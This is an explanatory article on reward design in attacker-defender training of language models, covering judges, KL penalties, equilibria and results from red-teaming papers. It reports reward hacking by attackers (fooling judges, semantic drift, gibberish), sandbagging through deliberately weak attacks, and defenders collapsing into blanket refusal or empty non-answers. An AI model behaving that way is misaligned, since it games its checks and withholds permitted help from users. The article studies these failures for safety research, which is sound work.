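# Reward design and degenerate equilibria in attacker-defender language model training

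## The training game and the wrong ways to win it

Attacker-defender training makes a language model harder to misuse by training it against another model that tries to break it. The *attacker* rewrites requests to make the defender respond wrongly. The *defender*, the model that developers hope to release, should answer every prompt safely and usefully. The method grew out of red teaming, in which developers attack their own system to find its weaknesses before others do. Early red teams wrote hostile prompts by hand and repaired the model afterwards. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) recast the two sides as players in a game. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a production-scale automated attacker that the company used to make its GPT-5.6 model more robust to prompt injections (hostile instructions planted in material that a model reads).

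The attacker and defender are both trained on a numerical reward based on a third model's judgments. Training makes any behaviour that raises this reward more frequent, including behaviour the designers did not intend.

### One round

A round starts with a *seed prompt*, a plain harmful or benign request that the attacker must rewrite without changing its intent. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pairs a request for a program that deletes government files with a harmless request for a program that reads public ones. If the round starts with the harmful request, the attacker might wrap it in a story or a made-up work assignment. The defender receives only the rewritten prompt and responds.

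A *judge*, which is a classifier or language model, then labels the exchange, and the training code turns its verdicts into reward. Liu and colleagues use the classifier WildGuard, which returns three yes-or-no labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. In the simplest scheme, a harmless response earns the defender +1 and the attacker −1, and a harmful one reverses the signs. The training code then makes one update for each role. In practice, the players complete a batch of rounds before each update. This process can take little compute. A typical experiment in Liu and colleagues' paper took two to four hours on four graphics processors.

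The updates use reinforcement learning, which trains a *policy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. For a language model, the actions are the next pieces of text. Training samples complete outputs from the policy, attaches a reward to each, and shifts the model's parameters so that high-reward outputs become more probable, without a correct answer to copy. *GRPO* (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm, rewards each sample by comparison with others drawn for the same input, so a mediocre rewrite of a hard seed is still reinforced if the other samples did worse. The judge can also be *pairwise*, meaning that it picks the better of two outputs instead of scoring each alone. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, prefer pairwise judges because language models give unreliable absolute scores and are better at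 choosing between two texts.

Training on reward alone can move a policy far from ordinary language. Designers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference model*, and add a *KL penalty* to discourage the policy from moving away from it. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, which measures how differently they spread probability over text. The penalty's weight is usually small. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.01, and *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) uses 0.005.

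### Payoffs and equilibria

The +1 and −1 scheme is a *zero-sum* game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a *non-zero-sum* game the payoffs need not cancel, and both players can do badly at once. Paulus and colleagues argue that safety training is naturally non-zero-sum, since the attacker's aim (a specific wrong answer) is not the exact opposite of the defender's aim (a good answer). Many of the defender's possible outputs achieve neither aim.

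A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies in which neither player can raise its own reward by changing its policy alone. Liu and colleagues prove that in their zero-sum game, a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe response to every prompt. If some prompt drew a harmful response, an attacker could send it every time and hold the defender to the worst possible reward. The defender would then gain by switching to plain refusal, which the reward model counts as safe, so the pair would not be an equilibrium.

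That proof depends entirely on the refusing defender. The theorem guarantees safe responses at equilibrium but not useful ones, and the paper states that it does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. Training could also reach a *degenerate equilibrium*, in which neither player gains by changing but the behaviour is not what was intended. *Blanket refusal*, a defender policy of refusing every prompt, harmful or not, can be such an equilibrium because the attacker cannot get a harmful answer by rewriting the prompt.

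A game may have many equilibria, and seemingly minor details can affect which one training finds. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, studied small zero-sum games with families of equally valuable equilibria. The reference policy determined which one self-play reached, and the policy's starting point did not. Unlike language games, these games were small enough to solve exactly. Still, the KL penalty ties a language model to a reference in a similar way, so the choice of reference model may affect more than how readable the text is.

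*MAGIC* (2026) sets a stricter condition than a Nash equilibrium. Because the defender moves second, after reading the prompt, it must give the best response to every possible prompt, not just do well on average over the prompts the attacker writes.

### Frozen, alternating and simultaneous opponents

Designers also choose when each player learns. In training against a *frozen opponent*, an attacker trains against a fixed defender, or a defender trains against a fixed set of attacks. In *alternating* training, which MAGIC uses, one player updates while the other stays frozen, and then they swap. In *simultaneous* training, both players update from the same rounds, as in GPT-Red and the systems of Liu and colleagues and Paulus and colleagues.

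A learner tends to overfit to a frozen opponent. Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as a defender on fixed attacks. It soon reached near-perfect harmlessness in training, but still gave harmful responses to 51% of jailbreak prompts from a separate test set. Training the attacker and defender simultaneously reduced that to 27%, compared with 74% before any training. Paulus and colleagues found that the benefit of training against an improving attacker depended heavily on the test. When they trained their attacker only to produce the right output format, not to attack better, harmful responses on the same jailbreak set rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. On HarmBench, another standard set of attacks, the rate barely changed, from 4.7% to 5.1%.

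### The unintended wins

Each player has its own ways of doing well for the wrong reason. The examples here are invented.

| Player | Unintended win | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Exploiting judge errors | The defender gives a dull history of locks, laid out in numbered steps, and the judge marks it as burglary instructions. |
| Attacker | Semantic drift | The seed asks for a stolen password; the rewrite asks for a film villain's speech about passwords. |
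| Attacker | Gibberish | The rewrite is a run of broken syllables, and the defender's reply is just as garbled. |
| Attacker | Repeating one trick | Every seed, on any subject, becomes a scene in the same school play. |
| Attacker | Refusing to attack | "I can't help with writing that prompt." |
| Defender | Blanket refusal | Asked how to boil an egg: "I can't help with that." |
| Defender | Non-answer | Asked how to boil an egg: "Eggs matter to many people, and there are many ways to think about them." |

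The attacker gains from judge errors because a false verdict earns the same reward as a true one. In *semantic drift*, a rewritten prompt no longer asks for what the seed prompt asked for. This earns reward because the defender is more likely to answer milder requests, and a judge that checks only whether the defender complied will count the answer as a successful attack. An attacker can also turn a benign seed into a harmful request and collect the reward for provoking a refusal. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the share of rewrites that kept the seed's intent fell to about 60%.

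Zero-sum scoring in particular rewards the attacker for eliciting gibberish. Paulus and colleagues point out that a garbled reply neither properly deflects a harmful request nor helpfully answers a benign one. The defender fails either way, and its failure counts as a win for the attacker.

Repetition is the easiest of these to explain. Once a framing works, reusing it is the surest way to earn reward, and a reward for success does not encourage variety. In the fixed-defender run just mentioned, 86.3% of attacks ended up using a single tactic, while under simultaneous training no tactic exceeded 30%. Simultaneous training does not always prevent repetition, though. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* examines the loss of variety in a pair of models that train against each other.

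An attacker can score better by refusing than by trying, even though a refusal never breaks the defender. A failed attack and a refusal both earn −1 from the judge, but a safety-trained model already gives refusals high probability, so refusing incurs almost no KL penalty. Successful attacks may also be so rare among the samples that training has nothing to reinforce. Paulus and colleagues found that the standard Llama 3.1 8B model refused to write attacks, so they replaced it with a version whose refusal behaviour had been removed. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) found that models aware of the adversarial aim sometimes held back without refusing, by writing weak attacks.

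The defender's obvious shortcut is to refuse everything. A refusal contains nothing harmful, so it always earns full reward on harmful seeds. Liu and colleagues therefore make half of their seeds benign and penalise refusals of benign prompts. This blocks blanket refusal, but the defender can still give a *non-answer*, a response that gives the user nothing useful without being worded as a refusal. A non-answer is harmless and a refusal classifier won't flag it, so it can pass on every label.

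### What the scores leave out

The main metric is usually the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that, according to a judge, drew a harmful response. The judge's errors carry over into this rate, and because it covers only harmful requests, a defender that refuses everything gets a perfect score of zero. Liu and colleagues compared their method with LLM-LAT, a defence that trains a model against disturbances to its internal activations. LLM-LAT nearly eliminated harmful responses, but it also cut the share of benign test prompts that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would answer from 92.4% to 0.4%.

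The column headings in these papers can also be confusing. In Liu and colleagues' tables, one "ASR" column shows compliance with benign prompts, so higher is better. "RTA" stands for robustness to attacks in those tables but for refusal to answer in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024).

Detecting *over-refusal*, the refusal of benign prompts, takes a separate test. The best known is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 safe prompts that look alarming, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%.

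XSTest measures only whether a model is willing to answer. Its annotators counted any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, even if it was inaccurate or irrelevant, so a useless answer can score as well as a good one. Automatic scoring adds errors. Simple text matching, for example, classified GPT-4's condolences for a dead hamster as a refusal because the reply opened with "I'm sorry". The prompts are also single English sentences, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the test can prove a weakness but that a good result proves little.

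*WildTeaming at Scale* introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset with harder cases. Its held-out test has 2,000 harmful prompts in jailbreak form and 250 benign prompts written to look like jailbreaks. A model whose safety training used only harmful examples refused 10.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, only slightly more than the 8.8% refused by a model trained on a balanced mixture. On WildJailbreak's benign prompts, the same two models refused 54.4% and 1.6%, so testing on XSTest alone would have missed the problem. Like XSTest, WildJailbreak records only whether the model refused, not how good the answer was. It is also a somewhat favorable test for the systems of Liu and colleagues and Paulus and colleagues, which draw their training seeds from other parts of the same dataset.

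Answer quality needs another measure. AlpacaEval, described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), gives a model 805 ordinary instructions and has a GPT-4 Turbo judge compare each answer with a baseline model's. The score is the percentage of wins. Early versions rewarded length. One GPT-4 model scored 22.9% when told to be brief and 64.3% when told to be detailed. A statistical correction, which estimates the win rate if both answers had equal length, narrowed that range to 41.9–51.6%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) shows that changing length alone could still move a model's corrected score from 23% to 29%.

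AlpacaEval can reveal damage that the refusal tests do not detect. In one run by Liu and colleagues, simultaneous training raised XSTest compliance slightly, to 97.1%, but lowered the AlpacaEval score from 36.91 to 20.99. The defender still accepted benign requests but answered them worse. But AlpacaEval uses everyday instructions, so a defender could refuse every benign prompt that merely sounds dangerous and lose little on it.

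*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions across eight subjects, with answers graded by a language model. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferences matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. Two weaker judges preferred an answer padded with a reworded copy of its own list in 91.3% of cases, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4.

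Stronger judges can be fooled too. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that returns the same irrelevant text to every question. It scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. It also won 86.5% of its AlpacaEval comparisons after length correction, so judging answers in pairs did not prevent the exploit. The researchers designed the text to deceive the judge, and their result does not show how often a defender would find something similar during training.

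## Attackers trained alone: gibberish, repetition and the KL penalty

Before researchers trained attackers and defenders together, they trained attackers against fixed chatbots. Only the attacker learns in these experiments, so the effects of its reward are easier to see. Repetition and gibberish were problems from the start.

### A weaker penalty against a fixed chatbot

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. The attacker, another copy of Gopher, wrote opening questions for a conversation. It had no seed prompt to stay faithful to, so any question that drew an offensive reply would do. A smaller classifier estimated the probability r that a reply was offensive, and the attacker received a reward of −log(1 − r), which keeps growing as r approaches 1. An output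 with no question mark received −3.

Perez and colleagues first sampled half a million questions from the untrained attacker and fine-tuned it on the 3.7% that drew offensive replies. They then started reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model, which also served as the reference model. The training loss weighted the KL penalty by α and the reinforcement learning loss by 1 − α, and they tried three values of α. In the table, Self-BLEU measures how much wording an attacker's questions share, so a lower score means more varied questions.

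| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Fine-tuned on successes | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.40 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.30 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

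At α = 0.40 the attacker was about as successful and as varied as the paid humans. At 0.30 it succeeded three times as often, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it had learned that asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked well. Liu and colleagues' attacker later settled on a single tactic in a similar way when its defender was fixed.

### Rewards for novelty

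*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) traced the repetition to the training objective. Neither the reward for success nor the KL penalty, which only compares the attacker with its starting point, encourages the attacker to find new prompts.

They therefore added a *novelty reward*, which falls when a prompt resembles those the attacker wrote earlier in training. One part measures shared wording and the other compares sentence embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. They also added a small *entropy bonus*, which rewards the attacker for spreading probability over many outputs. The attacker was GPT-2, with only 137 million parameters, and the KL penalty had a weight β of 0.001.

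In one task the attacker added a few words to the opening of a film review, and another GPT-2 model continued the text. The novelty-trained attacker elicited about as many toxic continuations as an attacker with the ordinary reward, and its prompts were much more varied. Against two instruction-following chatbots, it elicited toxic responses more often and its prompts were again more varied.

Hong and colleagues also varied β in the film-review task. Higher values gave more variety but fewer successes, and no value matched the novelty-trained attacker on both measures. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes outputs more random, also fell short. The entropy bonus alone helped only slightly, probably because it rewards randomness without accounting for what the attacker has already tried.

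For the instruction-following tasks they added a *gibberish penalty*. A public detector estimated the probability that a prompt was gibberish, and the training code subtracted that probability from the reward. Attackers easily learned to satisfy this term, but it did not prevent every exploit. The novelty-trained attacker sometimes gave the chatbot Dolly an unfinished sentence, which Dolly tended to continue instead of treating as a request.

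Hong and colleagues' novelty-trained attacker found 196 prompts that drew "toxic" replies from Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, which had a toxicity rate of 0% in its developers' tests. But several of the printed replies look harmless. In one, the chatbot politely explains that a question about a Chinese cook makes no sense, and the classifier gives it an 88% probability of toxicity. The attacker seems to have found errors in the classifier as well as, or instead of, weaknesses in the chatbot. Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people to provoke the same model, and none got a reply that scored above 50% for toxicity. They take this as a sign of the strength of automated attacks, but it could equally mean that people were trying to provoke the chatbot and had no reason to look for the classifier's mistakes.

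### Specific goals and a changing target

Later work changed the task as well as the reward. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. They used a language model to turn existing red-teaming data into thousands of specific goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success. The attacker's reward for success was the average of that test's result and the score from OpenAI's general moderation classifier.

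Beutel and colleagues multiplied this by a reward for staying close to an example attack. In the multi-step version, the attacker made several attempts at each goal, and later attempts earned more if they differed from earlier ones. One variant measured only differences in style, by removing the part of each embedding that encoded the goal. An attacker could raise its diversity score by padding its prompts with arbitrary text, so they added a length penalty.

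The table shows averages over three training runs. Diversity is the average distance between attack embeddings, so higher values mean more varied attacks. The last column shows attack scores based on the specific goal instead of general harmfulness.

| Attacker | Diversity | Success by moderation score | Success by specific goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward (moderation score only) | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0 |
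| Novelty rewards from Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Specific goals, single attempt | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Specific goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.03 |

The ordinary attacker produced nearly identical attacks, as in 2022. Attackers trained with novelty rewards did less well here than in the original experiments. Their success rate varied widely between runs, and Beutel and colleagues found that the attacks looked fairly similar to human readers, whatever the diversity score.

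The last column is evidence of semantic drift. The first two attackers had no reward for meeting the specific goals, so their near-zero scores are expected. The other two were rewarded for meeting the goals but still mostly ignored them. Because the success reward was an average, an attacker could collect up to half of it from the moderation classifier alone, and Beutel and colleagues report that their attackers often did this. In a separate experiment on prompt injection, where the goal test was the only measure of success, the trained attackers met their goals in 32% to 42% of attempts, compared with 2% for an untrained one.

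*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) found another problem with using embedding distance to measure variety. It examined attackers trained as GFlowNets, a method that *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) had brought to red teaming. A GFlowNet learns to sample outputs in proportion to their reward instead of maximising reward, so in principle it should find many kinds of attack. These attackers' prompts were far apart by embedding distance, yet many were rewordings of a request for someone's home address. Yun and colleagues therefore sorted prompts into categories of harm and measured variety across those.

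To fix this, they periodically fine-tuned the target chatbot to refuse the attacks found so far, which removed the reward for repeating them. They then reset the attacker to its starting point so that it would not keep using the strategies it had already learned. This added about 6% to the training time. When they hardened chatbots on the GFlowNet's attacks, 31.28% of the new method's attacks still succeeded. When they hardened chatbots on the new method's attacks instead, only 0.07% of the GFlowNet's attacks succeeded.

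The hardened chatbots learned only from refusals. Yun and colleagues tested one of them on six general benchmarks, including school mathematics and multiple-choice knowledge questions. Five scores rose slightly and one fell by about half a percentage point, but none of these benchmarks measures over-refusal.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

The trade-off that Perez and colleagues and Hong and colleagues found by trial can be calculated. Let π(x) be the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, π₀(x) the probability under the reference model, and r(x) the expected reward for x. With a KL penalty of weight β, training tries to maximise

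Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log[π(x) / π₀(x)]

where the sums run over all possible prompts and the probabilities π(x) must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the solution in a few lines. Add a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, differentiate with respect to π(x), and set the result to zero:

r(x) − β (log[π(x) / π₀(x)] + 1) + λ = 0

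Rearranging gives log π(x) = log π₀(x) + r(x)/β + a constant. The best policy, q, is therefore

q(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, training takes the reference model's probability for each prompt, multiplies it by the exponential of the reward divided by β, and rescales.

The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and it appeared in control theory in the 2000s (*Exponential families from a single KL identity*, 2026). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the divergence between π and q. The reference model then acts as a prior, and the reward acts as evidence that updates it.

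It also applies to the defender, with responses in place of prompts and the defender's own reward and reference model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same form for each player at equilibrium, with the reward replaced by the expected payoff against the opponent. When both players are learning, each one's best policy therefore changes whenever the other player does.

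### When gibberish wins

Suppose the reference model is about 10¹⁷ times less likely to write a gibberish prompt than a fluent one. This is a gap of 40 nats, the units of natural log-probability. Suppose also that the judge mistakenly gives the gibberish 1 more reward. From the formula, the best policy writes the gibberish exp(1/β − 40) times as often as the fluent prompt, so the gibberish is more common when β is below 1/40, or 0.025.

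| β | Cost of the 40-nat gap, in reward | Odds of gibberish against the fluent prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 1 to 500 million |
| 0.03 | 1.2 | 1 to 790 |
| 0.025 | 1.0 | Even |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 10²⁶ to 1 |

Lowering β from 0.03 to 0.02 takes the attacker from almost never choosing the gibberish to almost always choosing it. The comparison favors the fluent prompt because it includes only one gibberish string. If a million equally unlikely strings all fool the judge, their combined probability is a million times higher, and the threshold rises to about 0.038.

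Hong and colleagues' β of 0.001 is far below either threshold. At that weight, the 40-nat gap lowers the attacker's reward by only 0.04, while their separate gibberish penalty can lower it by up to 1. By this arithmetic, the gibberish detector, not the KL penalty, kept the prompts readable. The weights of 0.005 and 0.01 in more recent attacker-defender systems are also below 0.025. These comparisons are rough because training code differs in whether it sums the KL penalty over tokens or averages it. With averaging, a 40-nat gap over a 20-token prompt lowers the reward by only 2β, and the threshold becomes 0.5.

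The formula describes only where training would end. An attacker that starts as the reference model will practically never sample a particular prompt that is 10¹⁷ times less likely than a normal one, so it needs some reward along the way. Toxicity classifiers can supply that reward. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that they tend to give gibberish scores of around 0.2 to 0.3 when it should score zero, which is a good score early in training, when most real attacks fail. In a zero-sum game, gibberish may earn reward even if the judge makes no mistake, since a garbled reply from the defender can count as a win for the attacker.

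Raising β increases the penalty on all text to which the reference model assigns low probability, including good attacks. Lee and colleagues give three grammatical prompts with almost perfect toxicity scores. On the fluency part of the reward, a scaled log-probability under the reference model, a short prompt scored −26, while two more unusual prompts scored −83 and −88 because they were longer and more specific. Lee and colleagues expect that putting much more weight on toxicity would instead lead the attacker to text that exploits the classifier's mistakes and is very improbable under the reference model.

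Kwon and colleagues replaced the KL term with a cut-off on the average log-probability of the few least likely tokens in each prompt. A prompt that falls below the cut-off gets no reward, and any other prompt's reward is unchanged. A long fluent prompt is therefore not penalized for its length, but a short stretch of gibberish is enough to remove the whole prompt's reward. With this cut-off and other changes that made training more stable, their method found 134 distinct attacks, compared with 17 for an ordinary GFlowNet, and had a success rate of 92%.

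### Why a small advantage leads to repetition

The same formula works for groups of prompts, such as all the prompts that use one strategy. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) uses it to calculate how large a strategy's advantage must be before it takes over. If the reference model uses a strategy 1% of the time, the strategy's reward advantage over every other strategy must be at least about 9.2β for it to make up at least 99% of the trained model's output. That is 0.092 when β is 0.01. At Hong and colleagues' β of 0.001, it is 0.0092, or about one extra success in every hundred attempts.

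This helps explain why small changes in α mattered so much in Perez and colleagues' experiments. Dividing their loss by 1 − α turns it into the standard form with β = α/(1 − α), so lowering α from 0.40 to 0.30 lowered β from 0.67 to 0.43. Suppose the classifier rates the reply to one question 98% likely to be offensive and the reply to another 2% likely. At the higher β, the reward multiplies the odds of the first question relative to the second by 343. At the lower β, it multiplies them by about 8,800. These figures are illustrative, since the training code also rescaled its estimates of the reward.

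In principle, the KL penalty preserves some variety. If two prompts earn the same reward, the best policy keeps them in the same proportions as the reference model did. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from the formula that the penalty prevents collapse, because every output the reference model could produce keeps a nonzero probability. This guarantee is weak because that probability can be tiny. In the gibberish example at β = 0.02, the odds of the fluent prompt against the gibberish are 1 to 22,000, so the attacker almost always produces the gibberish.

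Real training can also produce less varied outputs than the formula predicts. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model can easily learn to repeat one successful output, but may be unable to represent the ideal distribution over all successful outputs. When β is small, training then moves toward repeating one output, and the penalty meant to preserve the reference model's variety can end up destroying it. This is a theoretical prediction, but it fits the 2022 results. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, and argues that the KL term only counteracts this and needs careful tuning. The novelty rewards, GFlowNets and changing targets all alter what the attacker gains from repeating itself, so they rely less on that tuning.

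### Drift and refusal are cheap

A KL penalty works best against gibberish, because gibberish is very improbable text. It works less well against semantic drift, because a rewrite that has strayed from its seed prompt can still be good English, and the penalty only discourages text that is improbable under the reference model.

Suppose a faithful rewrite succeeds 30% of the time, and a drifted one, which asks for something milder, succeeds 90% of the time. The reference model is instructed to keep the seed's meaning, so it gives the drifted rewrite a somewhat lower log-probability, say by 5 nats. The drifted rewrite then earns more after the penalty whenever β is below 0.6/5, or 0.12. With a higher β, a full point of reward would offset at most about 8 nats of improbability, and the penalty would outweigh the reward for many of the unusual, inventive attacks the attacker is meant to find.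 The 5 nats is an assumption, but the formula implies that no single β suits both problems when drift incurs a much smaller penalty than gibberish. Drift needs its own check on meaning, and the results of Beutel and colleagues suggest that averaging such a check with a general harm score is not enough.

The KL penalty is even smaller for the defender's shortcut of always refusing. If the reference model refuses a benign prompt 1% of the time, a defender that always refuses it, in the same words the reference model would use, has a KL divergence of only log(100), or 4.6 nats, on that prompt. With β at 0.01, this lowers the reward by 0.046. If the reference model refuses a borderline prompt half the time, always refusing it lowers the reward by 0.007.

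If the judge scores only harmlessness and wrongly flags one in ten answers to the benign prompt, refusing earns 1 and answering earns 0.9 on average. At β = 0.01, the best policy then refuses that prompt 99.6% of the time. If the judge never made this mistake, the rewards would be equal and the refusal rate would stay at 1%. So a small reward advantage is enough to produce blanket refusal, though the formula does not make it inevitable. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts. Learning to refuse harmful requests can therefore raise refusals of benign ones, even where refusing earns no extra reward.

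These figures for drift and refusal are calculated, not measured. Perez and colleagues and Hong and colleagues varied the penalty when training attackers, but they measured success and variety, not drift. The nearest evidence for models in the defender's position comes from work on training assistants with human feedback. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), summarising earlier experiments, compares an explicit KL penalty with stopping training at the same distance from the reference model. The penalty gave a higher training reward, but no more of the quality that the reward was supposed to represent.

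Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a stronger version for some kinds of judge error. If errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extremely large errors are not rare enough, a policy can get arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the reference model. The reward models they tested did not appear to have heavy-tailed errors, and a reward with a fixed maximum cannot have them. However, a defender can gain reward by refusing even without an enormous error. In the example above, an average advantage of 0.1 was enough, and a designer could remove it by penalizing refusals of benign prompts by more than that.

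## Defenders trained alone: the collapse into blanket refusal

Researchers who trained defenders without a learning attacker ran into blanket refusal early. Most of their methods used a training loss instead of a judge's reward, but the problem was the same. If training penalises only harmful answers, a defender can avoid any penalty by refusing every request.

### Why refusing everything is good enough

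Suppose every training prompt is a harmful request phrased as a command, and the defender earns 1 for a harmless response and 0 for a harmful one. The defender could follow the intended rule and refuse harmful requests, but it would earn the same reward by refusing all commands or refusing everything. It may therefore learn whichever rule requires the smallest change to its parameters.

When every training prompt is harmful, strong attacks make refusing everything more rewarding than judging each request, because a defender that judges will sometimes be wrong. If it recognises 90% of disguised harmful requests and complies with the rest, it earns 0.9 on average, while a defender that refuses everything earns 1. Adding benign prompts reverses this. If half the prompts are benign and answering them earns 1, blanket refusal earns only 0.5.

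Even large commercial models can base refusals on how dangerous a request sounds. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model two versions of a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks, both asking for the same details. The model fully answered the neutrally worded version and refused the one that sounded more sinister.

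Training only on harmful prompts does not always make a model refuse everything. The model that *WildTeaming at Scale* trained only on harmful examples still answered most of XSTest's safe prompts.

### R2D2 and the polite request

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced an early defence of this kind, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), along with a set of attacks of the same name as the paper. R2D2 trains a model against GCG, an automated search for a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. A single search took 20 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model, so R2D2 maintained a pool of attacks and kept improving them during training.

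Its main loss has two parts. The "toward" part makes a fixed refusal sentence more probable after an attacked prompt, and the "away" part makes the harmful answer less probable. Neither involves a benign prompt, and the same sentence is the right reply every time. According to Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, R2D2's developers had to add a third part, trained on ordinary conversations, to stop the model from refusing everything. In simplified form, training minimises

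−log P(refusal | attacked prompt) + log P(harmful answer | attacked prompt) − log P(good answer | ordinary prompt)

The third part did not fully solve the problem. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered a harmful request once they phrased it politely. Datasets of harmful requests, such as HarmBench, tend to use commands. The model had apparently learned to base its refusals on grammar, which made it both less useful and less safe.

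Standard benchmarks did not detect the collapse into refusal. Evaluators usually run multiple-choice tests such as MMLU without the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's message in normal use. A model can therefore refuse most requests in conversation and still do well on the test. MT-Bench does use the template, but it also did not reveal the collapse because its questions are not phrased like the harmful training prompts.

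Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the slow search with *continuous* attacks, which make small changes to the numerical embeddings of the prompt's tokens. Their two methods, CAT and CAPO, needed at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. CAT still trains on ordinary conversations, while CAPO uses no benign data and instead keeps the model's probabilities close to the original's, much as a KL penalty does. Models trained with either method refused far fewer of 40 harmless commands than R2D2 did, but the researchers noticed the same sensitivity to phrasing in them. When they varied CAPO's settings on Google's small Gemma model, the results ranged from a robust but useless model to one less robust than the original.

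Later researchers still tune their settings to avoid this kind of damage. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses an R2D2 baseline with 80% adversarial and 20% ordinary examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, it cuts the baseline's learning rate to a quarter of the usual value to keep accuracy on ordinary inputs from collapsing.

### Latent adversarial training

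*Latent adversarial training* applies the attack to the model's internal activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) start with a harmful prompt and two prepared replies, one harmful and one a refusal. They search for a small disturbance to the prompt's activations, at four layers, that makes the harmful reply as likely as possible. With the disturbance in place, they update the model to make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. The method took about nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, while R2D2 took more than 6,500 times as much.

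Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 2 on a mix of harmful prompts and ordinary conversations. For Llama 3, they trained on harmful prompts and penalised KL divergence from the original model on ordinary conversations. Their Llama 3 model complied with 99.8% of a set of benign requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful prompts.

Yet when Liu and colleagues compared defences, this method, which they call LLM-LAT, made a Llama model refuse nearly every safe XSTest prompt. They also tested a Qwen model and another defence, circuit breakers. In the table, lower is better in the first column of results, and higher is better in the other three.

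| Model and defence | Harmful responses to WildJailbreak attacks | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 67.5% | 92.4% | 98.4% | 24.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LLM-LAT | 13.8% | 0.4% | 82.4% | 9.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, circuit breakers | 31.2% | 93.6% | 89.2% | 25.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 86.4% | 94.8% | 99.2% | 35.04 |
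| Qwen2.5 7B, LLM-LAT | 22.8% | 55.2% | 88.4% | 32.22 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, circuit breakers | 86.5% | 95.2% | 99.6% | 35.52 |

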